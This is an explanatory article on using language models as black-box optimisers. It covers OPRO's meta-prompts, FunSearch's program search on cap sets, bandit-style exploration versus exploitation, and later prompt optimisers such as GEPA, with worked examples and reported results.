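# Language models as optimisers: OPRO, FunSearch, ReEvo and REx, and the balance between exploration and exploitation

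## What does it mean to use a language model as an optimiser?

Optimisation is the search for the best member of a set according to some measure. Given a set X of candidates, such as delivery routes, circuit layouts, computer programs or sentences, and a function f that assigns each one a numerical score, the aim is to find an x in X for which f(x) is as high as possible. When a lower number is better, as with the length of a route, the search maximises the negative of that number.

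If f is a smooth formula, its gradient, the list of its slopes in every direction, shows which small change to x would raise the score fastest. Many problems have no gradient. Words cannot be varied by arbitrarily small amounts, and changing one character can stop a good program from running. Without a gradient, a search can only propose a candidate, score it, and use the score to choose what to propose next. The search has a budget, which is a limit on evaluations, on calls to a model, or on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When the budget runs out, the search returns the best candidate it has found. The best-so-far score after t candidates is the maximum of f(x₁), …, f(xₜ), so it never decreases.

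A large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, can propose the candidate solutions. Four systems do this in different ways. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) and used it mainly to find wordings of an instruction that make another model more accurate. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, which looks for programs that construct mathematical objects or make packing decisions. *ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches for heuristics, practical rules for solving a problem well without proof that the answer is optimal. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presented REx, which repairs programs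 that fail some of their tests.

### The loop

All four run the same loop. OPRO's main case, finding an instruction that helps a model solve school arithmetic problems, is a good example because every piece of it is readable. The loop starts with the prompt, the text given to the model. OPRO's prompt lists earlier instructions with their scores, worst first: "Let's figure it out!" with 61, "Let's solve the problem." with 63, and so on. Some sample problems follow, then a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

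The model that answers the prompt is the proposer. OPRO sends the same prompt eight times and gets up to eight different instructions, because the model picks its words partly at random. The evaluator then scores each candidate. In OPRO, a second model attempts a set of arithmetic problems using the new instruction, and a program calculates the share of correct answers. In FunSearch, the evaluator runs the proposed program and discards it if it exceeds a time or memory limit or returns something invalid. The loop adds the new candidates and their scores to the population, the stored set from which it builds its prompts, and begins the next round.

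The language model's parameters stay fixed during the search. What the search has learned is stored in the population of candidates and reaches the model only as text. This works because of in-context learning, the ability of large models to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) describes such models as pattern-completion engines, for which the natural continuation of several good candidates is another of the same kind. Sorting the candidates from worst to best makes improvement part of the pattern.

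The search depends heavily on its evaluator. Language models produce plausible but wrong text, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the evaluator to guard against this, so that a bad proposal wastes only one round. They add that their method works best when scoring is efficient and the score is graded. A simple pass or fail doesn't show which failed proposals are closer to succeeding. Tang and colleagues, whose programs ultimately either meet their specification or do not, rank the failures by the fraction of tests each one passes. A score can also be an estimate. OPRO scores its arithmetic instructions on 3.5% of the available training problems, so an instruction that happens to suit that sample will look better than it is.

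### What the model replaces

Evolutionary algorithms used this loop long before language models existed. They keep a population of candidates that changes from one generation to the next. Selection chooses which members become parents, usually favouring high scores. Mutation makes a child by altering one parent, and crossover makes a child by combining several. Meyerson and colleagues write both as one operation, in which a child x is drawn at random from a distribution g(P) that depends on the set of parents P. The operation is mutation if P has one member and crossover if it has more. Many of these algorithms also use elitism, which passes the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. This prevents the population from losing its best member by chance, so its top score never falls, but it doesn't ensure that the score ever reaches the optimum. A proof that it does, under stated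 assumptions, is called a convergence guarantee.

Genetic programming applies this scheme to computer programs, and its weak point has always been the mutation step. A researcher must specify in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution may use, which requires knowledge of the problem and limits what the search can find. Most methods then alter the code at random. Small random changes work for the weights of a neural network, because a small enough change has a small effect, but they tend to break code. Random mutation also rarely finds several changes that only work together. If a random edit corrects a given error one time in a hundred, it will correct five separate errors at once about one time in ten billion.

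From 2014 onwards, according to Meyerson and colleagues, several groups trained small neural networks on the solutions from a search in progress and drew new candidates from them. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) instead used a model already trained on diffs, the records of changes that programmers leave in repositories such as GitHub, each with a short message about its purpose. To mutate a program that described a simulated walking robot, Lehman and colleagues gave the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model wrote the change. In February 2023 Meyerson and colleagues used a language model for crossover. They pasted a few parents into a prompt one after another, with no instruction to modify them, and took the model's continuation as the child. Other groups used language models that year to design neural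 networks and improve the wording of prompts, and OPRO and FunSearch belong to the same wave of work.

The language model replaces the hand-written mutation and crossover rules, while the population, selection and scoring can stay much the same. *MuEvo* (2026) still uses this design, keeping ReEvo's loop but evolving several cooperating heuristics instead of one.

A language model's biases are harder to observe during a search than those of a hand-written mutation rule, whose writer knows which changes it makes and how often. If every candidate ends up looking alike, the problem may reward that kind of program, or the model may tend to write it. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) points out that selection pressure makes these two causes hard to tell apart.

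### Exploration and exploitation

Every search of this kind has to divide a limited number of model calls between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation uses calls to improve the candidates that score best so far, while exploration uses them to learn whether new or little-tried candidates lead anywhere. Tang and colleagues illustrate the choice with a program that passes 80% of its tests and another that passes 60% but has had fewer attempts at repair. Exploitation favours the 80% program, but small repairs may not be able to fix its remaining faults. A search that only exploits can get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate better than all its neighbours but worse than something further away, while a search that only explores makes no use of what it has learned.

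The sampling temperature of the language model that proposes solutions controls part of the balance between exploration and exploitation. The model gives every possible next token a score z and then draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the model is 2.7 times as likely to pick it at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore moves proposals from close variations on what the prompt contains towards stranger ones. OPRO uses a temperature of 1 by default. ReEvo adds 0.3 to its temperature while generating the initial population, to make it more diverse.

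The choice of candidates for the prompt also matters, since the proposer can build only on what it is given. OPRO shows it the 20 best. FunSearch draws two programs at random, favouring high scores through the same exponential formula with scores in place of z. ReEvo pairs heuristics at random and requires only that their scores differ. This is much more exploratory, but ReEvo balances it with a separate step in which the model rewrites the current best heuristic.

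The methods also differ in how many candidates they keep. OPRO includes only the top twenty instructions in its prompts, and one that drops out never returns, so the effective population is small and becomes more uniform as it improves. FunSearch keeps a large pool of programs and divides it into islands, groups that evolve separately, so that one successful family cannot take over the whole pool. REx never discards a program, and each keeps some chance, however small, of being chosen for another repair.

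Finally, a search may restart. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and seeds each with the best program from a surviving island. REx can choose a blank program, which means writing a new solution from scratch. OPRO never restarts; it stops when the model finds no further improvement or after a set number of steps.

### The bandit problem

The bandit problem is the cleanest mathematical form of this dilemma. It takes its name from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, each with an unknown average payout, and must repeatedly choose which one to play. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject to William Thompson, who in 1933 was considering which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical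 trial when the evidence so far favours one but is thin.

Regret is the reward a player loses compared with always pulling the best arm. On average, it equals the sum, over the inferior arms, of how much less each arm pays than the best one times the expected number of pulls it receives. (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this version pseudo-regret.) Suppose two arms pay 0.5 and 0.6 on average, and a player pulls each 50 times. Pulling only the better arm would earn 100 × 0.6 = 60 on average, while the even split earns 25 + 30 = 55, so the expected regret is 5. The sum gives the same result, 0.1 × 50 = 5.

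An even split is pure exploration. Suppose each arm pays either 1 or nothing, and the player tries each ten times, then stays with whichever has paid more, choosing at random if they are tied. The trial phase adds a regret of 1. The worse arm is ahead after those twenty pulls in about a quarter of cases, and counting ties, the player commits to it about a third of the time, which adds a further regret of 8. Expected regret is roughly 3.6, lower than for the even split, but a player who commits to the worse arm never finds out. Better strategies keep testing the arm that looks worse, but less and less often. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the standard lower bound, which says that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls. An algorithm counts as solving the problem if its regret grows no faster than that. The regret of an even split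 grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

In the loop, each stored candidate corresponds to an arm, and each refinement, meaning a prompt that asks the model to improve that candidate given its feedback, corresponds to a pull. The fit is imperfect because every refinement produces a new candidate, which adds an arm. Regret also depends on the reward from every pull, whereas someone using an optimiser usually cares only about the best candidate at the end. Tang and colleagues address this second mismatch by giving a reward only when a refinement solves the whole problem, so earning reward soon means finishing in few calls.

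Bandit methods have many other uses with language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) covers more than 100 papers that combine the two, on tasks from choosing prompts to choosing external tools. The sampling strategies it lists include Thompson sampling, which REx uses. This method draws a plausible value for each arm from current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

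### How the four systems differ

| System | What it searches | What the prompt contains | What picks the candidate to build on | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Instructions for another model, or direct solutions such as routes | A task description, the 20 best candidates and their scores; for instructions, also three sample problems | The proposer itself, from the 20 in the prompt | 200 rounds of 8 instructions |
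| FunSearch | Programs that construct a solution | Two earlier programs in order of score, and the header of the function to write | A program database, by a random draw that favours high scores and short code | About a million proposals |
| ReEvo | Heuristics, as code | Two heuristics marked better and worse, with a written reflection on the difference; or the current best with accumulated reflections | Random pairing, plus a fixed rule that always rewrites the current best | 100 heuristic evaluations |
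| REx | Repairs to a faulty program | One program and a test that it fails | About ten lines of code that apply Thompson sampling | 300 model calls, or 64 for visual puzzles |

Of the four systems, only OPRO lets the language model choose which earlier solutions to build on. In FunSearch, ReEvo and REx, ordinary code makes that choice, and the prompt doesn't mention the alternatives.

The search budgets differ just as widely, and the papers measure them in different units. Tang and colleagues count model calls. Ye and colleagues argue for counting evaluations, because a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model in many of their runs, cost about $0.0003, while a single evaluation in their simplified circuit-design problem took over 20 minutes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had evaluations that took little computation and room for a million proposals, so they chose a fast model over a better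 but slower one. A search with a million attempts can let most of them fail, but one with a hundred has to get more out of each, which is why ReEvo makes extra model calls to reflect before it writes any new code.

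## How does OPRO improve solutions by showing the model its past scores?

In OPRO, the proposer chooses what to build on and how to change it, so the search strategy has to come from the text OPRO sends to the proposer. Yang and colleagues call this text the meta-prompt because, in their main application, it is a prompt for writing prompts.

### The meta-prompt

When OPRO searches for instructions, the meta-prompt consists of the history (the 20 best instructions in ascending order of score), three sample problems and a request for a better instruction. Each score is the instruction's accuracy, rounded to a whole number, and a note above the list explains that higher scores are better. OPRO draws the sample problems, with their correct answers, at random from the training set. A placeholder in each problem shows where the new instruction will go, since an instruction that precedes a question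 needs different wording from one that begins the answer. OPRO asks for the new instruction in square brackets so that a program can extract it.

OPRO proposes eight instructions at each step and runs for 200 steps by default, so a search tries up to 1,600 instructions. On GSM8K, a collection of grade school arithmetic problems, the evaluator attempts the same 260 or so training problems with each instruction, so a full search can take more than 400,000 answers.

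OPRO lists past instructions in ascending order of score, which puts the best ones closest to where the proposer starts writing. Yang and colleagues found that this order led to higher final accuracy, and reached it sooner, than descending or random order. They suggest that it helps because of recency bias, the tendency of language models to produce text similar to the end of their prompt, but they didn't test this explanation. For route lengths, where lower is better, OPRO uses descending order so that the best still comes last.

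The scores help too. A sorted list without them shows which instruction is better but not by how much, and the search did worse when Yang and colleagues hid them. Removing the three sample problems also hurt, because the proposer then had little information about the task. Ten samples were not clearly better than three, perhaps because the extra samples crowd out the history. These comparisons used one pair of models on two tasks, with three runs per setting, so they are better evidence for the general design than for the exact numbers.

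### The 2023 tests on lines and routes

Yang and colleagues first tested OPRO on small mathematical problems, which show whether a model can follow a trend in a list of scores. In the linear regression test, the model had to find the slope w and intercept b of a line fitted to 50 noisy points. The meta-prompt listed earlier pairs (w, b) and their errors but left out the formula for the error, since a model that sees the formula can often work out the answer directly. Each search started from five random pairs, with w and b each between 10 and 20.

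The models needed more steps when the answer was farther from that region. GPT-4 needed 4.0 steps on average when the true pair was (15, 14), 12.2 steps for (25, 23) and 50.4 for (36, −1). It also tried fewer distinct pairs than GPT-3.5 Turbo or Google's text-bison in every setting. When the list showed the error falling from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three to propose (8, 4), in effect estimating a slope from the list.

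The same habit can trap the search. Suppose w is 1 too low and b is 25 too high. The line passes near the middle of the data, where x is about 25, so the fit is poor but not terrible. Raising w by 1 alone triples the squared error, and lowering b by 1 alone makes it slightly worse. Only a large change to both at once fixes the line, but the models often changed one number at a time. Yang and colleagues found that sampling several proposals per step made this less common.

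The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Yang and colleagues generated five problems of each size and measured how much longer the best route was than the optimal route found by a specialised solver. They compared OPRO with two simple heuristics. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city. Farthest insertion finds where each remaining city would add the least distance to the route, then inserts the city whose least added distance is greatest.

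| Cities | OPRO with GPT-4 | OPRO with GPT-3.5 Turbo | OPRO with text-bison | Farthest insertion | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 30.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 133.0% | 219.8% | 9.8% | 19.7% |

All three models solved all five 10-city problems. Ten cities allow 181,440 different routes, and GPT-4 reached the optimum in 9.6 steps on average, or fewer than 80 proposals, which is much better than guessing. At 50 cities, no model found an optimal route. GPT-4's routes were about as good as those from the farthest insertion heuristic, though five problems are too few for a precise comparison, and the heuristic needs no model calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo's routes were more than twice the optimal length. Yang and colleagues did not design OPRO to compete with specialised solvers,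 and they name two limits: large problems do not fit in the prompt, and some functions are too bumpy for the model to work out which direction lowers the value.

### Searching for instructions

OPRO did better at finding instructions, where no specialised solver exists. In the best-known result, the evaluator was PaLM 2-L, a Google model, which solved 34.0% of the GSM8K test problems with no instruction. It solved 71.8% with a phrase that earlier researchers had found by hand, "Let's think step by step." It solved 80.2% with OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

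Most of the gain came in the first six steps. The search started from "Let's solve the problem.", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at step 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. The instruction about a deep breath appeared at step 107, so the last two points of training accuracy took about 800 further proposals. Once a much better instruction enters the list, the proposer writes others like it, and these gradually push the weaker ones out of the top 20. The average quality of the eight proposals therefore often rises sharply several steps after the better instruction is found.

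Small changes in wording had large effects. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% on the test set and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. Instructions with similar meanings can therefore have very different scores, which is one reason to generate several candidates from each meta-prompt.

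The gain also depended on the evaluator. With text-bison, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, the best hand-written phrase scored 65.6% and the best from OPRO scored 68.5%. The best instruction that GPT-4 proposed scored 62.7%, below the hand-written one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step." by more than five percentage points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. The GSM8K instruction also helped on two other sets of maths problems, raising PaLM 2-L's score from 85.7% to 95.3% on one and from 44.9% to 54.3% on the other.

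These GSM8K figures are slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues report the instruction with the highest test score for each pair of models. With 1,319 test problems, chance moves a score by about a point either way, so picking the highest score can hardly explain a gap of more than eight points, though it could explain much of a gap of three.

### What the history and the temperature contribute

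Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which was to ask for 50 instructions at once and keep the best. They gave the proposer only the sample problems and the starting instruction with its score. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test set. After about the same number of proposals, the iterative search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. On a task about sports the gap was smaller, with 80.0% for the one-step method and 84.5% for the iterative search. Feedback clearly helped here, although the comparison covers only two tasks and the one-step prompt contained only one scored example.

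EvoPrompt, a rival method from the same year, shows the model two parent prompts and asks for a crossover and a mutation, without giving it scores or sample problems. When both methods started from two generic instructions on GSM8K, both versions of EvoPrompt lowered accuracy, while OPRO raised it steadily. With better starting instructions on the sports task, one version of EvoPrompt improved, though less steadily than OPRO.

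Yang and colleagues also tried sampling temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for the proposer, and the default of 1.0 did best. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, so eight calls with the same meta-prompt give essentially one instruction. If that instruction is already in the history, the next meta-prompt differs only in its three sample problems, and the search can stall. At 0 and 0.5 the search often stayed on the same instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2.0 the proposals often didn't reflect the history, and the scores didn't rise steadily.

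The number of proposals per step involves a similar trade-off. If the total number of scored instructions is fixed, making more proposals per step allows more exploration from the same history but leaves fewer steps to learn from the results. Eight proposals per step gave the best results overall among the tested values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

Whatever the settings, instructions that score poorly drop out of the history, so the proposer has no record of which kinds have already failed.

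### Overfitting

Overfitting was common, meaning that instructions suited the training examples better than new ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points higher than test accuracy. Each task has at most 250 examples and OPRO trained on 20% of them, so it scored each instruction on 50 problems or fewer. One lucky answer therefore raises the score by at least two points, and a search that keeps the best of hundreds of instructions will tend to keep lucky ones.

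Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for this effect. Suppose a search scores k candidates on the same n problems and none is truly better than the starting prompt. The best of them will still appear to be better by about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference in score between a candidate and the starting prompt. With σ = 0.181, n = 100 and k = 9, this comes to 3.8 percentage points. In the search that gave those numbers, the winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points, and on new problems it scored slightly below the starting prompt. The formula treats candidates as independent, which successive proposals are not, so it overstates the effect when they are all much alike. It does show that the number of problems matters more than the number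 of candidates. Going from 8 candidates to 1,600 less than doubles the expected illusion, while cutting the problems from 200 to 50 doubles it.

Yang and colleagues argued that overfitting does less harm if all instructions overfit by a similar amount, because the instruction that scores best on the training set then still scores best on other problems. When they set aside a validation set, a group of problems that the search never uses, accuracy on it rose and fell with training accuracy. They therefore didn't use a validation set by default, but suggested using more training problems and fewer steps to reduce overfitting.

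### Smaller models

OPRO relies on the proposer to notice patterns, so it should work less well when the proposer is weak. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested this on GSM8K with open models from Meta and Mistral and with Google's Gemini Pro. The same model served as proposer and evaluator, and each search ran for 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

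| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same phrase with two worked examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 48.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 |

OPRO helped the largest model and, oddly, the smallest Llama model, whose best instruction was "The correlation is present". On the other three, it did worse than the fixed phrase "Let's think step by step". This was partly because of where the search began. If the history had contained that phrase from the start, the search could not have ended with an instruction that scored lower on its training sample. But the models were also weak optimisers. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B the linear regression problem, it replied that it had tried gradient descent without success and asked for help. The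 wording of the meta-prompt also mattered. Four versions gave that model scores between 10.4% and 31.2%, so the researchers had replaced the work of writing an instruction with the work of writing a meta-prompt. Finding the best instruction for Gemini Pro took 21 hours, compared with 4 hours to test the fixed phrase.

*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) reports a case of a weak proposer getting its task wrong. On a problem with two permitted labels, OPRO with Google's Gemma 2 9B produced a prompt that told the evaluator to answer "Positive" or "Negative", which were not the labels. Three more runs gave the same score. Switching to the larger Qwen2.5 32B produced large gains on two of four tasks and a small gain on a third, but the optimised prompt for the fourth was still worse than the original.

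### Misreading the problem or miscalculating the answer

OPRO may fail on numerical problems because the model doesn't identify which direction leads to better solutions, or because it identifies the direction but gets the arithmetic wrong. Yang and colleagues noticed errors of the second kind in 2023. Models made up function values, and they proposed pairs already in the list while describing them as new.

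Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tried to separate the two causes using problems whose best solution has a known shape. The main problem is to divide a fixed amount of power among K radio channels to maximise the total data rate. Channel i has a floor fᵢ, which is higher for noisier channels, and its optimal power is xᵢ = max(μ − fᵢ, 0). The power fills the channels like water poured into a vessel with an uneven bottom, up to a level μ. With floors of 1, 2 and 5 and a budget of 3 units, the level is 3 and the channels receive 2, 1 and 0 units.

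Guo and Bereyhi tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 30 random problems of each size. With one attempt per problem, o4-mini gave a valid answer about half the time with 90 channels, and Gemini did so more than half the time with up to 170. Many invalid answers came very close to the optimal pattern. In one example with a limit of 60, o4-mini's allocation added up to 60.45. With more channels, the most common error was listing the wrong number of entries.

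The models could often fix such faults when told about them. Guo and Bereyhi allowed up to five attempts, each with feedback on errors or on the objective value. This is refinement in a single conversation, without OPRO's ranked list. With this feedback, o4-mini's share of valid answers stayed above half up to 130 channels, and Gemini gave valid answers to more than 90% of problems with 200 channels.

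This is good evidence that faulty execution causes many of the failures, but not that it causes all of them. When the goal was data rate per unit of power, which is harder because the objective is a ratio, the models gave more answers that were valid but not optimal. On 40 channels, o4-mini found the optimum on a single attempt in only about 3% of cases. The prompt for the main problem also contained the formula and a hint that balanced allocations tend to do better. OPRO's proposer gets neither the formula nor the hint, so the study does not show whether models can work out the direction of improvement from scores alone.

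### How later prompt optimisers changed the recipe

A score shows that an instruction failed on some problems, but not how it failed. Yang and colleagues tried adding failed problems to the meta-prompt, but this made little difference. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer the evaluator's full reasoning and tool calls on a few problems, along with written feedback such as a compiler's error message. The proposer diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few problems, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the population.

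GEPA also replaces the sorted list with a different way of choosing which prompt to improve. For each validation problem, it finds the prompts with the highest score. It discards any prompt that another one matches or beats on every problem, then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of problems on which it has the top score. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three problems and prompt B solves only the third. A search that always improves the prompt with the highest overall score would never choose B. GEPA chooses B a third of the time, because it may contain a lesson that A lacks.

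Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with a small open model, keeping the rest of GEPA unchanged. GEPA's rule raised average accuracy by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the best four. In their example run, always improving the best prompt produced one quick gain and then used up the budget trying to improve a single candidate. Across six tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad, the best of the earlier optimisers in the comparison, reached 59.1.

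GEPA uses most of its budget for validation rather than for generating prompts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) therefore separates the two. Its method builds a population of 100 prompts, checking each new one only on the few problems that prompted the revision, and then scores 20 of the 100 on the full validation set. At least one of the method's two versions beat GEPA, which had 30 full validations, in seven of ten comparisons, though having two versions gave it two chances to win each time. Picking the 20 mostly at random worked about as well as choosing them with a trained predictor.

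Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, questioned whether a population is needed. Their system, ReAPO, is a single agent that improves one prompt over five or six rounds, studying the failures and going back to an earlier version if the score drops. It roughly matched GEPA on six public tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, and its optimisation cost $17.40 in total, against $64.50 for GEPA. But on an insurance task, an early revision told the model to reply in plain text instead of through the required submission tool, and every later version kept the mistake. ReAPO scored 80.2 on that task and GEPA scored 90.3, because GEPA keeps a population and can continue the search from another candidate.

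In the same study, Dumitrescu and colleagues also ran ReAPO with only the total score after each round, which is close to a modern test of OPRO's feedback. The result depended on the proposer. On questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 68.5 to 39.3, no better than without optimisation, while the stronger GPT-5's fell only from 68.2 to 66.8. But on a private meeting-scheduling task, GPT-5's score fell from 71.1 to 36.1. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 knew the public tasks from its training and so needed little feedback on them. The total score alone was not enough feedback for the unfamiliar scheduling task.

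Richer feedback also gives a search more to memorise. OPRO's instructions were mostly a sentence or two long, whereas in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after a second. The added lines were lessons named after particular tasks, and some of the lessons seemed to contain details of those tasks. The prompt did not transfer well to new tasks.

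How much prompt optimisation helps now depends on the model and the task. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two recent reasoning models. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 82.8% to 90.4% with one and from 85.2% to 90.8% with the other, but neither improved on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. Some pairings improved, some did not change and the rest got worse.

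Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain from any of four optimisers on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash, though many of their tests used only 20 problems, too few to detect a small gain. They argue that a better prompt can correct misunderstandings about format and instructions but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks or stop a token limit from cutting its answer short. On gpt-6, however, GEPA raised the score on a financial analysis task by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of that gain to GEPA working out the scoring rules from its feedback and writing them into the prompt.

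## How does FunSearch discover new results by searching over programs?

FunSearch works on problems where a short program can check an answer exactly and with little compute, so a search can test a million proposals or more. Prompt optimisers score a prompt by another model's answers to a sample of problems, which takes a lot of compute and gives only an estimate.

### The cap set problem

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch mainly on the cap set problem, which concerns strings of n digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Mathematicians treat these 3ⁿ strings as points in an n-dimensional space. Three different points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a set with no three points on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one in each dimension.

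In dimension 2 there are nine points, from 00 to 22, and {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set. Any two points lie on exactly one line, so if both are in the set, the third point on that line cannot be. The pair 00 and 01 rules out 02, 00 and 10 rule out 20, 01 and 11 rule out 21, 10 and 11 rule out 12, and 00 and 11 rule out 22. These are the five remaining points, so none can be added, and no other cap set in dimension 2 has more than four points.

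The largest cap sets in dimensions 3 to 6 have 9, 20, 45 and 112 points, and nobody knows the maximum in any higher dimension. Checking every possibility is infeasible. In dimension 8, which has 6,561 points, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that the search space has a size of around 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

Mathematicians also study how fast the size of the largest cap set grows with the dimension. Pairing every point of a cap set in dimension n with every point of one in dimension m gives a cap set in dimension n + m, whose size is the product of the two sizes. Combining many copies of a set of size s in dimension n this way shows that the growth rate per dimension, called the capacity, is at least s^(1/n). The 112-point set gives a lower bound of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved in 2017 that the capacity is at most 2.756.

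### A fixed skeleton and one evolved function

The user of FunSearch supplies an evaluator, a skeleton and a starting function. For cap sets, the evaluator checks that no three points lie on a line and returns the number of points. The skeleton is a greedy algorithm that scores each of the 3ⁿ points with a function named `priority`, sorts the points by score, and adds each in turn unless it completes a line with two points already in the set. FunSearch rewrites only `priority`, which starts as a single line that returns 0 for every point.

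When all priorities are equal, the algorithm takes the points in list order. If that is numerical order, it selects the 2ⁿ strings that use only two of the three digits. This gives four points in dimension 2, which is the best possible, but only 256 in dimension 8, about half the best known size, and any improvement has to come from a better ranking.

This skeleton can build any cap set, because a function that returns 1 for the set's members and 0 for all other points will rebuild it. Every function that runs also produces a valid cap set. A weak function produces a smaller set instead of an error, so the search still gets a graded score.

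For each prompt, FunSearch draws two functions from the population, names the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`, and adds the header of an empty third function, `priority_v2`. The model then writes the body of `priority_v2`, and the version numbers suggest that each function should improve on the one before. Including two earlier functions worked better than including one, and adding more brought diminishing returns. The model was Codey, a fast Google model for writing code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that it used much context about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with occasional interesting ideas.

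Codey writes four completions per prompt at a temperature of 1. FunSearch runs each completion with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory, and adds those that produce a valid set to the population with their scores. By default, 15 samplers request code from the model while 140 evaluators test it, and neither group waits for the other.

### Why the search looks for a program

FunSearch searches for a program that generates the solution, and the program can be much shorter than the solution. To write out a 512-point cap set in dimension 8 directly, a model would have to produce 4,096 digits, and one wrong point could make the set invalid. The largest object that FunSearch built has 237,984 strings of length 24, but the program that generates it has only a few lines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expect good solutions to most problems of interest to be highly structured, and a structured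 object usually has a short description. FunSearch in effect looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

People can also read a program. The function that produced the 512-point set repeatedly compared the digit in position i with the digit in position i from the end. By counting how many of these pairs matched in each point, Romera-Paredes and colleagues could describe the whole set as four groups of 128 points. The first group consists of the points without zeros in which at least two of the three pairs match.

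### Keeping the population diverse

FunSearch divides its programs among ten islands to stop one family of programs from taking over. Each island starts with a copy of the user's starting function, and a new program always joins the island its two parents came from. Every four hours, FunSearch restarts the five weakest islands, each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to separate experiments. One experiment can get stuck with programs that are hard to improve, and running several lets FunSearch drop the stuck ones and give the others more time.

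The resets also reduce variety, because a restarted island shares its ancestry with a surviving one. A two-day run has about a dozen resets, so by the end all ten islands may well descend from a single original island and differ only in changes made since they split.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by their scores on every test input, so any number of trivial rewrites of one program count as a single option. Suppose it tests each program in dimensions 3, 4 and 5. Two programs that build sets of 9, 18 and 40 points belong to the same cluster, even if their code is very different. A program that builds sets of 9, 20 and 38 points belongs to another cluster, although its average score is the same.

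To pick a program, FunSearch first picks a cluster. If cluster i has the score sᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

where T is a temperature, as in a language model's choice of tokens. If an island has two clusters whose scores are 1 apart, FunSearch chooses the better one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5.

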